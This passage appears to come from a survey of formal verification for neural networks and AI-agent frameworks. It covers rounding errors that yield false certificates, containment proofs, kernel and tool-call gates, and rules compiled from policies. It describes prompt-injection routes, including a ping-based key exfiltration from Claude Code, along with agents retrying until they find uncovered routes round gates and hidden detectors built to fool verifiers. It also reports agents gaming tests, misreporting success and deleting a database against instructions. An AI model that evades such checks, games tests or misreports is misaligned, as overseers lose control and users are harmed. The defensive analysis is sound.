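These certificates are more useful if the neighbourhood matches a known source of error. If a sensor's reading is never more than ε from the true value, a certificate for all inputs within ε of the reading also covers the true value, so the sensor's error can't have changed the network's answer. Murray's check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop, so a system could run it on each new input and switch to a simpler controller when the check fails. The system would then have certificates for the inputs it encounters,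 even if none resembles a test example.

An aircraft encounter is easier to deal with than a photograph because a few numbers with known limits describe it. Engineers can choose a region of these values that covers a whole kind of situation, and the aircraft can check that it is inside the region before relying on the proof. Bak and Tran's speed range is one such region.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

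Most verifiers reason about networks as if computers calculated with exact real numbers. But computers usually use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each step. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ equals 0, whereas (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 equals 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs on two computers.

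Rounding can also affect the verifier. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used floating-point numbers and that their precautions against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding could produce false certificates. They darkened an image until a verifier called MIPVerify barely certified it, then looked for a nearby image on which the network almost changed its answer. Tiny random changes to the second image were sometimes enough for rounding errors to change the answer. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of carrying out the network's arithmetic, and it worked in 82 of the 320 cases. The arithmetic method with the largest rounding errors, which is also fast, accounted for 32 of the 82.

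Jia and Rinard's certificates were for darkened images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for unaltered test images. Jia and Rinard warned that verifying a slightly larger neighbourhood than the one claimed offers no guarantee against such failures, because an attacker who designs the network can make its rounding errors as large as they like.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently on different computers. They added a hidden detector to a network that recognises handwritten digits. One detector adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it, which gives 512. If the computer starts with the huge number instead, each 1 is lost in rounding and the result is 0, which makes the network give wrong answers. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic could still miss this, because it would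 get 512 in either order.

The researchers made three such networks and ran them in eight environments, which differed in software, processor and the number of images handled at once. They also tested ten verifier set-ups on them:

| Detector | Environments in which it triggered | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest for verifiers | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
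| Hardest (the 512 ones) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With one common library on a graphics processor, the first network classified 98.11% of images correctly when it handled ten at a time but only 0.11% when it handled them singly. Szász and colleagues also made networks that fail at either 32-bit or 64-bit precision, and every verifier set-up missed a failure at the precision it wasn't using.

This is a serious problem for anyone who accepts a stranger's network because a verifier approved it. It is weaker evidence about networks that their owners trained honestly, and the hardest detector never triggered in the environments tested. Szász and colleagues offered no fix, but they noted that a verifier can be sound if the computer always performs operations in a known order and the verifier follows the same order and rounding rules.

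### Replies and fixes in 2026

Murray's results support this distinction between ordinary and manipulated networks. For three ordinary image networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search at the normal radii found none. Murray then manipulated the networks by adding a constant of a million or more inside each one and cancelling it in the next layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic but leaves large rounding errors. The manipulated digit network was still 98.33% accurate, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For the manipulated CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

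Murray fixes the check by adding an allowance for rounding. The original check requires m > Lε, where m is the network's margin (the gap between its highest score and a competing score), L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change, and ε is the radius of the neighbourhood. Lε is therefore the most that the margin could change within the neighbourhood. The new check requires m > Lε + E, where E is a proved limit on the effect of rounding anywhere in the neighbourhood. It rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and issued no certificates for the manipulated networks at the normal radii.

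The drop in certified images depends on the task. On handwritten digits, the certified share fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, or to 33.0% if engineers first measured the network's rounding errors by running it at higher precision. At 16-bit precision, the method certified nothing. The proof assumes standard rounding and doesn't cover some of the shortcuts that specialised chips use. Murray proved the underlying theory with a proof assistant, but the program that performs the check is unproved.

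Another approach is to translate a network into C code and check the code with software verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that the usual file formats for networks leave out details of the arithmetic that a verifier would need. According to Murray, software verifiers still work only on small networks, and α,β-CROWN and several other leading tools continue to assume exact arithmetic.

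Rounding has also caused trouble for the verification competition. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that slightly broke a problem's limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required inputs to obey the limits exactly and ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the same software. They acknowledge that borderline cases might still give different results elsewhere.

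On small devices, engineers often store a network's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. In *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026) found that the resulting errors were rare and hard to predict but could be serious. They consider Jia and Rinard's suggested remedies too inefficient to be practical. Their alternative calculates the most significant digits first and works out more only when the answer depends on them. They have written the software, but it is slow on ordinary processors, and they are still developing hardware to speed it up.

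## A proof about the software around an AI agent

Verifiers can't yet prove much about networks as large as the ones in AI agents. But the model in an agent only produces text, and ordinary software has to turn that text into an action such as opening a file. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved a property of this software, called the agent framework, without assuming anything about the model. They applied their method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. In PocketFlow, a developer lays out a workflow as nodes joined by labelled arrows. Each node does one job and then names an action, and the framework follows the arrow labelled with that action to the next node.

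### Treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions

Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represented the AI model as a procedure with no body, declared only to return a value of type `Action`. A proof therefore has to allow for every value of that type at every step. This over-approximates the model's behaviour, so the proof covers a helpful model, a confused one, one that follows an attacker's instructions, and one far more capable than any that exists.

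The simplified framework below (not PocketFlow's own code) shows why a proof can succeed on such weak assumptions:

```python
def handle(action, state):
    if state.steps >= MAX_STEPS:
        return "no effect"
    state.steps += 1
    if action.kind == "read" and action.path.startswith(FOLDER):
        return ("read", action.path)
    if action.kind == "tool" and action.name in ALLOWED_TOOLS:
        return ("tool", action.name)
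    return "no effect"
```

The function returns an event, which is the framework's effect on the world. If the model's action is to read the payroll, the path fails the test on the fifth line and nothing happens. The model's reasons for the action make no difference, because the function receives only the action itself. This code can perform a read in only one place, so a proof about reads only has to cover that place and the condition that guards it.

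### Two premises and an induction

The theorem concerns two descriptions of the framework, an abstract model that captures what the framework may do and a detailed model of how it operates. Write s for the state before a step, a for the action that arrives, e for the event and s′ for the state afterwards. Each model has a policy Π(s, a, e, s′), which is true of permitted steps and false of all others. The theorem has two premises:

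1. Every step of the abstract model satisfies its policy, whatever sequence of actions arrives.
2. The detailed model refines the abstract one. They start in corresponding states. Whenever the detailed model takes a step from a corresponding state, the abstract model can take one on the same action, with a corresponding event, and end in a corresponding state. If that abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the detailed step satisfies the detailed policy.

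It follows that every step of the detailed model satisfies its policy, whatever the AI does.

The proof is by induction over the steps. Suppose the detailed model receives the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. It starts in a state that corresponds to the abstract model's starting state. If the two models' states still correspond when aᵢ arrives, the second premise guarantees an abstract step on aᵢ after which they correspond again. Repeating this for every i gives a complete abstract run with the same actions. The first premise covers all sequences of actions, including this one, so every step of the abstract run is permitted. Each detailed step is then permitted too, by the last part of the second premise.

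The induction is short because most of what must be proved is in its two premises. Someone has to prove both of them for each new framework, and Dafny checks the result.

### The three rules for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney proved three rules for PocketFlow, which has four kinds of action:

- Every path that the agent reads starts with the path of its workspace folder.
- Every tool that the agent calls is on a list of permitted tools.
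- The number of steps never exceeds a fixed maximum.

(The first rule is about the text of the path, which only roughly matches the written rule that the agent stays in its folder.)

The second rule covers a tool's name but not what the agent does with it. If an email tool is on the list, the agent could leak a confidential draft from its folder without breaking any of the three rules. Moon and Varshney cite stolen data, irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring as reasons for wanting a proof like theirs. A framework could have a rule against each of these, but the PocketFlow rules prevent them only if the owner keeps the tools that could cause them off the list.

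A secrecy rule has to cover anything computed from secret data, as well as the data itself. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, do this with LLMBDA, a small language for writing agents. Every value in LLMBDA carries a label such as "secret" or "untrusted", and anything computed from it inherits the label. A tool can then reject anything labelled secret, including a summary of a secret draft. Their main theorem is, roughly, that secret data cannot affect what an outsider observes, except through whether the program finishes. They proved it in Lean for every program in the language, including agents that write and run code.

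Moon and Varshney claim the first deductive verification of an agent framework, and Garby and colleagues claim the first agent harness with machine-checked security theorems about its running program. Both claims can be true, because one proof is about limits on which actions a framework carries out and the other is about limits on how information moves through a program.

### Effects that must pass through the interface

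To extend their result from the detailed model to the running system, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, which means that every externally visible effect of the system corresponds to an event in the model. Their corollary states that, under this assumption, every such effect satisfies the policy. A workflow developer can break the assumption by accident. PocketFlow's nodes are ordinary Python, so a node could open a file directly instead of asking the framework for a read event. The theorem would still be true, but it would not cover that file access.

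The trusted base does not include the AI model, its training or its prompts. It does include:

- the policy itself
- the definitions of which states and events in the two models correspond
- effect exclusivity
- Dafny's verifier and compiler
- the code that turns the model's text into a value of type `Action`

Dafny's compiler translates the verified program into Python. Moon and Varshney tested the Python with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. These tests support the translation's correctness but don't prove it. The guarantee also applies only to the Python that Dafny generated. An owner who installs the ordinary PocketFlow package runs different code, and would need some reason to think the two behave alike.

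Moon and Varshney rank safety methods by the strength of their guarantees. They put their own method at the top, as "universal", and call sandboxes, which restrict a whole process from outside, only "empirical". They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, as an example of how a sandbox can fail. But their theorem doesn't cover kernel flaws either, and the ranking compares how many action sequences a method covers, not how many kinds of effect. A sandbox can stop a node from opening the payroll directly, which the PocketFlow proof can't rule out. For an owner who doubts effect exclusivity, a sandbox may therefore cover more of the risk, even though the evidence for it is weaker. Moon and Varshney recommend using both.

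### What happens when the agent gets a shell

The guarantee is strongest when the agent can take only a few specific actions. Suppose instead that the owner adds a tool called "shell", which runs any command the agent types, to the permitted list. The agent then uses it to print the payroll. The framework records a single call to "shell", and all three rules hold because there was no read event, the tool was on the list, and the step count was below the maximum. The proof is still correct, but the owner has learned only that the agent used the shell.

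The framework could inspect each command before running it, but a command can be a whole program, so a gate that blocked every harmful command would also have to refuse many harmless ones. Moon and Varshney write that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". Replacing the shell with a few single-purpose actions would help the owner more, although the agent could then do less.

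Many of the rules that people write for agents are about effects that a shell can produce. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, collected the instruction files for coding agents from 64 popular software projects. They extracted 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 told the agent to do something or not to do it. They then sorted these rules by what a checker would have to observe:

| What a checker would have to observe | Share of rules | Example |
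|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or how it communicates | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of files | 38% | Use one kind of variable declaration rather than another |
| A single command, file access or network connection | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several such events, in order or linked by data | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

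The last two rows contain 607 rules, or 45% of the total. The operating system can enforce these because it handles every command, file access and connection. The shares are approximate because an AI system did most of the sorting and human reviewers checked 100 statements.

Whether enforcing a rule requires the operating system depends on the agent's tools. A framework with a few narrow actions could enforce the rule about the main branch alone. But some tools can start other programs, and a check on tool calls covers only the call that started them. Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane to enforce rules inside the operating system's kernel, and tested it on 114 simulated sessions in which an agent broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three systems that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of those in which the forbidden effect happened inside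 another program. These results don't contradict Moon and Varshney's theorem, because the agents had general-purpose tools, and effect exclusivity at the tool interface is false for such agents.

Enforcement in the kernel also leaves gaps. In a second test, Zheng and colleagues gave an agent 361 workplace tasks that each asked for something harmful. Without enforcement, the agent did harm in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these and missed 28. In some of the missed cases, the harm was in a message or the contents of a file, neither of which ActPlane inspects. In others, ActPlane had a suitable rule, but the harm happened inside a separate service it wasn't monitoring. So a gate in the kernel also depends on the assumption that the important effects pass through it.

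### A safety condition about an empty list

Moon and Varshney had AI models write the specifications and proofs. A model that can see a program's code may write a specification that merely describes the code, and the code will then meet that specification no matter what it does. To prevent this, they hid the code from the model writing the safety property. They gave it a description of the framework's interface and a template with fields for the paths read, the tools called and the number of steps.

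Each specification then had to pass three checks, which they call gates:

1. Dafny must be able to parse it and check its types within 30 seconds.
2. The proof must fail if someone strips out nearly all of its supporting facts.
3. The proof must fail if an AI model introduces a plausible modelling error.

They tried each of two workflows twice, once with the code hidden and once with it visible. Everything passed all three gates, and Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each of the four runs used 1.6 million to 3.4 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

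One of the workflows read files, which suited the template. The other looked up documents to answer questions and could open only those on an approved list. Its code kept the opened documents in `docs_read` and the approved ones in `allowed_docs`, but the template only had the fields `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`.

The AI could not see the code, so it used the fields available to it, treating each opened document as an entry in `tool_calls` and the approved list as `allowed_tools`. The names were misleading, but the proof showed that every opened document was on the approved list.

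With the code visible, the AI recognised that documents and tool calls were different things, and it never put anything in `tool_calls`. The safety condition was

for every t in `tool_calls`, t is in `allowed_tools`.

This condition is true of an empty list, whatever `allowed_tools` contains, so it was vacuous, like the AWS assertion that could never run. It would have passed even if the workflow had opened every document.

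The gates missed this because they tested other parts of the proof. The second gate removes supporting facts, such as the fact that the recorded history has as many entries as there have been steps. The proof that the detailed model refines the abstract one depends on these facts, so it fails without them whether or not `tool_calls` is empty. The third gate also changes the supporting part of the proof. Both gates correctly showed that the proof as a whole had content, but neither tested each safety condition separately.

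Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that, for every safety condition, the system can reach a state in which the relevant list is not empty. This would have caught the empty `tool_calls`, but it would also flag lists that are empty for a good reason. The same specification left the list of read paths unchanged, with a comment that the workflow had no node for reading files. If the comment is right, the folder rule was vacuous but harmless, and only the step limit still restricted anything. Someone who understands the workflow therefore has to judge whether each empty list is a mistake.

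One specification can't show how often AI-written proofs have this fault. Moon and Varshney noticed it because they had a second version for comparison, which most developers won't have.

### Gaps that someone can choose

Nobody found any errors hidden by Clousot's false assumptions, so perhaps the gaps in an agent's guarantee will be mostly harmless too. Agents spend much of their time on routine work, and an uncovered path does damage only if the agent takes it and does something harmful there. Even when Zheng and colleagues gave an agent 361 tasks that asked for harm, with no enforcement, it caused harm in only 29% of them, although it may have tried and failed in some of the others.

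A checked interface changes which paths an agent takes. It blocks every forbidden action it covers, so the agent can reach a forbidden result only by an uncovered route. An agent that tries again after each refusal will keep failing until it happens on such a route, even if it has no malicious intent and is only trying to finish its task. Suppose one in 200 of the ways it might try is uncovered. A single random attempt gets through 0.5% of the time, but at least one of 300 independent attempts gets through about 78% of the time.

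Whether an agent keeps looking for a way round a rule may depend on how the gate refuses. When ActPlane blocked an action without explaining why, the agents went on to comply with the rule in only 31.4% of cases. When it told them which rule they had broken and how to comply, they did so in 97.7% of cases. This suggests that fewer agents look for a way round the rule after a clear refusal, but the figures don't show how many did, since an agent that failed to comply could also have given up.

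Attackers deliberately look for gaps and can turn a negligible one into a serious one. Garby and colleagues give an example from CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks secret data in agents. Whether CaMeL's policy stopped a run could reveal one bit of a secret. Researchers usually tolerate a leak that small. But ordinary Python code around the tracked part restarted failed runs, so an attacker could recover the whole secret one bit at a time, which would take 128 runs for a 128-bit key.

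Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve, because it depends on whether deterministic software matches its specification. This is right as long as effect exclusivity is true, since a more capable model then has nothing extra to exploit. If it is false, the same gap exists for every model, but a stronger model is more likely to find and use it.

So the Clousot result is a reasonable guide to gaps that nobody would gain from exploiting, such as a rounding error in a progress report, but a poor guide to gaps that lead to a file, a payment or a network connection. An owner learns more about those by deliberately trying to exploit them, as the Android researchers did by planting data leaks, than by watching ordinary use.

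### How three papers state their limits

Two other 2026 papers prove properties of the software around an agent. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes a design in which agents can only propose changes to a shared record. A central program accepts a change only if the resulting record satisfies a list of rules. If one agent wants to spend $45,000 and another $60,000 from a budget of $100,000, the budget covers either purchase but not both, so the program rejects whichever comes second. Sterling proves that the record always satisfies the rules, whatever the agents propose.

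Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, protect an agent's long-term memory from instructions that an attacker has planted there. One of their theorems is about tools that can do damage. Every argument that reaches such a tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, in exactly that form, for that tool. (An AI model can do the approving instead, but the theorem doesn't establish that it approves the right things.)

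Sterling states the limits most briefly, in a passage near the start that lists what the theorems cover, including buggy rules, hallucinations and hostile proposals, and what they leave out. The system enforces a rule even if it is badly written, and the theorems don't ensure that outside events are recorded correctly. Sterling later assumes that all the surrounding software works. One of Sterling's systems decides when to publish details of a security flaw, and normally waits for a fix or a deadline. If the surrounding software wrongly records that a fix is out, the system can publish too early while its record satisfies every rule. Yet Sterling also writes that, if the rules capture the real policies, "the rest of the components can be evil, not just dumb". That is true only of components that can do nothing except make proposals.

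Moon and Varshney are more explicit. They name the ways a deployed system could still fail, and they report the vacuous condition as a limitation of their own checks. They also put effect exclusivity into the corollary, which makes it hard to quote the result correctly without that condition. The title, "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment", leaves out these limits. The abstract restricts the guarantee to the framework's typed actions but doesn't mention that effects might bypass them. Someone who reads only the first page could easily conclude that the proof covers everything an agent does.

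Jiang and colleagues go much further, separating the theorems that Lean has checked from those they proved only on paper, which include all their results about memory shared between users. They list ten differences between the Lean model and the system described in the paper, and explain what each assumption contributes and how it might fail. They also index 18 attacks and limitations, of which they say five are fully dealt with under the stated assumptions and the other 13 are at least partly unresolved.

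All this makes the document more than 140 pages long, and Jiang and colleagues offer the Lean code only on request, so few readers will check the claims. But someone with a particular worry can look it up in the index. The list of remaining problems even includes tools that take no arguments. These satisfy the theorem vacuously, because it restricts the arguments that reach a sensitive tool. If an agent had such a tool for deleting the user's account, it could call the tool at any time and the theorem would still hold. Jiang and colleagues advise owners who want to prevent this to put a separate gate on the tool itself.

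## From a written rule to a rule a machine can check

PocketFlow's three rules were easy to make precise because each was about a path, a list of names or a number. Companies write most of their rules as sentences for people. For example, an airline's customer-service agent might have the rule "do not cancel a non-refundable booking". Before software can enforce it, someone has to define "non-refundable" and decide which of the agent's tools the rule applies to.

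τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes an airline policy with a longer version of this rule. The agent may cancel a booking if the customer made it in the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if it is in business class, or if the customer has insurance that covers the reason. It may not cancel once the customer has flown any part of the trip. In code, this might be:

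```python
def may_cancel(booking, now, reason):
    if booking.any_part_flown:
        return False
    return (now - booking.created <= timedelta(hours=24)
            or booking.cancelled_by_airline
            or booking.cabin == "business"
            or (booking.insured and reason in COVERED_REASONS))
```

A gate, which is software that checks each tool call before it runs, would use this function whenever the agent tried to cancel a booking. Something can go wrong at every step between the sentence and its effect:

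1. Someone turns the sentence into a condition. The list of covered reasons may be incomplete, and the code can't tell whether the customer's stated reason is true.
2. Someone attaches the condition to a tool. If a second tool can also change a booking's status, the agent can cancel through that one.
3. The gate looks up the facts. If an employee entered the wrong cabin class, the gate applies the right rule to the wrong facts.
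4. The tool updates the airline's database. The booking now counts as cancelled there, but the refund may fail, or a partner airline may keep the seat occupied.

### Prompts and enforced rules

The airline could avoid this work by putting the policy in the agent's prompt. τ²-bench does this, and some of its airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, five times on each of the 50 airline tasks. It succeeded in 29.6% of the runs. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up in the wrong state although no tool had reported an error. An agent might cancel a booking it should have left alone, receive the usual confirmation and tell the customer that all is well. The airline can't have the agent try again after such a failure, because the log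 contains no sign of it.

They then added four handwritten gates. These checked whether a booking qualified for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the agent was changing the number of passengers, and whether it had read a record before altering it. Success rose to 42.0%, a gain of 31 successful runs, or about 18% of the 176 that had failed. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same increase.

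Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate. It blocked 161 calls, none of which appear in the benchmark's correct solutions. In one task, the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents without gates handled this correctly at most once in 16 attempts, while agents with gates did so all 16 times, because the gate checked the booking in the database instead of relying on what the customer said.

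The main argument for enforcing rules outside the model is that a deterministic gate makes the same decision every time it gets the same call and the same facts, whereas an instruction in a prompt only makes some behaviour more likely. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls reliance on prompts "Pretty Please policy enforcement". In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent deleted a production database after clear instructions not to change anything. Ordinary access controls could have stopped the deletion whatever the model output. Baracaldo accepts that some rules, such as not flattering users, are too vague for a deterministic check, but recommends one wherever the rule is precise enough.

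*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often an agent breaks the rules in its prompt. With an open 26-billion-parameter model, 66.3% of the calls that changed the airline's data violated the policy, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of when the customer has to confirm. With a gate, the figure was 2.6%.

Prompts help against attackers, but not enough. AgentDojo tests agents on data that contain planted instructions. On its banking tasks, repeating the user's request in the prompt reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 31.9%, and a gate reduced it to zero.

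More capable models probably break fewer rules, which would make gates less useful. When Reddy and colleagues tested the more recent gpt-5.2, their gates blocked something in 43 of 250 runs, and the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They haven't repeated this experiment, and some of the blocks may have been mistakes.

A gate enforces a bad rule as consistently as a good one. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, and 40 of those calls made changes that are part of the correct solution. Even when a block is correct, the agent may fail to find a permitted alternative. In one task, the gates kept blocking the agent's attempts and it never succeeded. If one of these gates crashed, the system let the call through, so a gate enforces its rule every time only if its own code doesn't fail.

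### Rules written by a language model

Handwritten rules take an engineer's time, so several groups have had language models write them. Yu and colleagues built NOMOS, which does this but treats the model's rules as untrusted. It splits the policy into clauses and asks a model to turn each clause into candidate rules, which name some tools and a condition from a fixed list. NOMOS repeats this step five times, checks the candidates and keeps those that appear in most of the runs.

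The checks use the candidate, the tool descriptions and two tables that people prepare in advance, without a language model or a theorem prover. For each condition, one table lists the tools that can change whether it is true, and the other lists the inputs it reads.

τ²-bench's policy for an online shop, for example, tells the agent to establish who the customer is at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers. No conversation could have got past this point. NOMOS found the problem by comparing the rule with the first table, and removed those two tools from the rule.

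It found five kinds of structural defect:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Shop (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires the customer's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an input that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and NOMOS can't narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
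| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

After NOMOS also merged duplicates and dropped rare candidates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, and 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not function.

The deadlock check examines one rule at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem.

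Some defects make a gate block too much, and others stop it from blocking anything. In AgentDojo's travel and office tasks, one rule was supposed to stop the agent from emailing strangers. Its condition read an input called `recipient`, but the email tool's input was called `recipients`. The condition never found a recipient to check, so the gate let every email through. The rule was vacuous, like PocketFlow's condition about an empty list.

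NOMOS checks for this defect and replaces any such condition with a broader one that can read the tool's inputs. The first two columns of figures below give the share of attack pairs (a user's task combined with an attacker's goal) in which the attack succeeded through a tool call. The last two give the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Attacks, check off | Attacks, check on | Completed, no gate | Completed, gate with check |
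|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack (workplace chat) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 2.1% | 0.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

Only the Slack figures isolate the effect of the check. For the other tasks, the rules with and without it came from separate runs of the language model and differed in other ways too. But when Yu and colleagues applied the repair to the rules that lacked the check and replayed the 59 successful attacks, the gate blocked at least one of the attacker's calls in each attack.

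### The cost in completed tasks

The gate lowered the agent's completion rate on the Slack tasks by 76 percentage points, which would make the agent nearly useless there. Much of this drop came from the repair that stopped the attacks, because the agent still completed 57.1% of the tasks with the defective rules.

The repaired rules let the agent send messages or open links only if the user had named the channel, person or address. But Slack users often ask for things like a summary of an article that a colleague has posted. The agent has to open a link it found by reading, and an attacker's planted message would have it do the same. The gate can't distinguish the two, so any version of this rule that stops the attack will also stop the task. The loss on banking tasks was only 8.3 points, because users mostly name the people they want to pay or have paid them before.

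The gate may even have helped on the airline tasks, where the estimated chance of completing a task in all three of three attempts rose from 23% to 37%. τ²-bench already counts a forbidden change as a failure, so blocking the change gives the agent another chance to get the task right. A gate therefore interferes least with task completion when the forbidden action would have made the task fail anyway.

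### Rules that work but don't match the policy

A rule can pass all the structural checks and still be wrong. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rule to recordings of an agent without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

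Replay works best for catching rules that block nearly everything, and it missed a subtler error in the airline rules. The policy says customers can't modify basic economy flights, but it lets them upgrade to a better cabin on the same flights. The compiled rule blocked both kinds of change. The handwritten rules used to score the agents contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it. Yu and colleagues found it when a stronger model reviewed the blocked calls against the full policy.

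Other rules were too weak. A travel policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants. The compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. A planted instruction could therefore get the agent to create a calendar event when the user had asked for an email, and this happened in one run.

A clause can also end up with no rule. NOMOS produced candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop policy. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop with the gate on, 21 were of two clauses that NOMOS had no rule for.

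People make similar mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not for `ping`, which tests whether a computer is reachable. `ping` first looks up the computer's address by name. An attacker could plant an instruction that made the agent put a secret key into that name, and the lookup would send the key to the attacker's server. The rule about commands did not fully cover its aim, which was to keep secrets on the machine.

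### Compliance and safety

Even a rule that matches the policy controls only what the software records. In the banking tests, the gate allowed payments to anyone the user had named or paid before, and it refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent responded to a planted instruction by sending money to someone the user had paid before. These payments complied with the rule, but the user hadn't asked for them.

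Ciliberto and colleagues call a system compliant if its records satisfy the agreed conditions, and safe if the actual state of the world satisfies them. Suppose a family gives an agent a travel budget of €2,000, and the agent books a hotel for €1,950. If the payment service then adds an undeclared €80 fee, the family pays €2,030. The system is compliant, because its records are still within the budget, but it is not safe.

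They show how to close this distance for payments. For each payment j, let rⱼ be the amount that the software sets aside in its records, uⱼ the spending limit on the instruction it sends to the payment service, and aⱼ the amount the service actually charges, including fees. If

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

for every payment, the total charged can't exceed the total set aside. The gate keeps the total set aside within the budget, so the actual charges stay within it too.

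The second inequality holds only if the software records each amount before it sends the instruction and never removes or reduces an entry. If the software waited for receipts, the agent could send several payments before the first one appeared in the records. The agent must also have no other way to pay, which is effect exclusivity again.

The first inequality holds only if the payment service keeps all charges within the limit and refuses charges that have no instruction. If the service might exceed a limit by up to €80, the software has to set aside that €80 as well. It would then record €2,030 for the hotel with a €1,950 limit, and the gate would reject the booking.

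Of the conditions introduced at the start, the two inequalities provide fidelity, because the records remain a valid upper bound on what the family has paid. Adequacy then follows by arithmetic if the family only wants to stay within the budget, but it may want more. A contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, as Ciliberto and colleagues point out, so an agent could satisfy the contract and still book a trip that nobody can take.

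Fidelity can be harder to establish for other records. A booking service's digital signature shows that a confirmation is genuine, but not that the hotel will keep the room. The family can count a recorded confirmation as a room only by relying on the hotel to honour the confirmation until a stated time.

### Can anyone show that the gaps are closed?

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem in two. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they have written down, as with the mismatched travel dates. The model gap is the difference between the conditions a check assumes and those in the real world, as with the undeclared fee.

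In the paper's main example, an agent had to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. It made the program about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but the new program didn't store the values. The test values were predictable, so it regenerated them when needed. Nobody had written down that the program must keep whatever its users give it, and the tests used values unlike those in real use.

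Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, no one can generally certify that either gap is closed. People often don't know what they want until they see a case they dislike. For example, a manager may not realise that large refunds need a person's approval until an agent has paid its first four-figure refund. The model gap is also hard to rule out, because a more detailed description of the world is still a model and may leave something out. Real-world tests can't cover every rare or future condition either.

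They allow exceptions for narrow, fixed problems. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible input pairs and one correct answer for each, so both gaps can be closed for its arithmetic. The gaps would reopen if someone also cared how the circuit behaves when it overheats.

Their claim is convincing for the airline's policy as a whole but less of an obstacle for a single prohibition. They count the requirement gap as closed only if the written rules permit exactly what people would accept. To prevent wrongful cancellations, the rules only have to forbid every cancellation that people would reject. The airline could do this today by taking the cancellation tool away from the agent. Letting the agent grant the cancellations that customers are entitled to is harder, because the airline then has to specify correctly which ones to allow.

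The model doesn't have to match the world exactly either. The family's software can't predict what a hotel will charge, but it only needs an upper limit. This reduces much of the model gap to a few specific assumptions, such as that the payment service respects its limits. Nobody can certify in advance that another company will keep doing so, so Krentsel and colleagues are right that the gap remains. But the family can put the assumption into a contract and check it against each month's statement.

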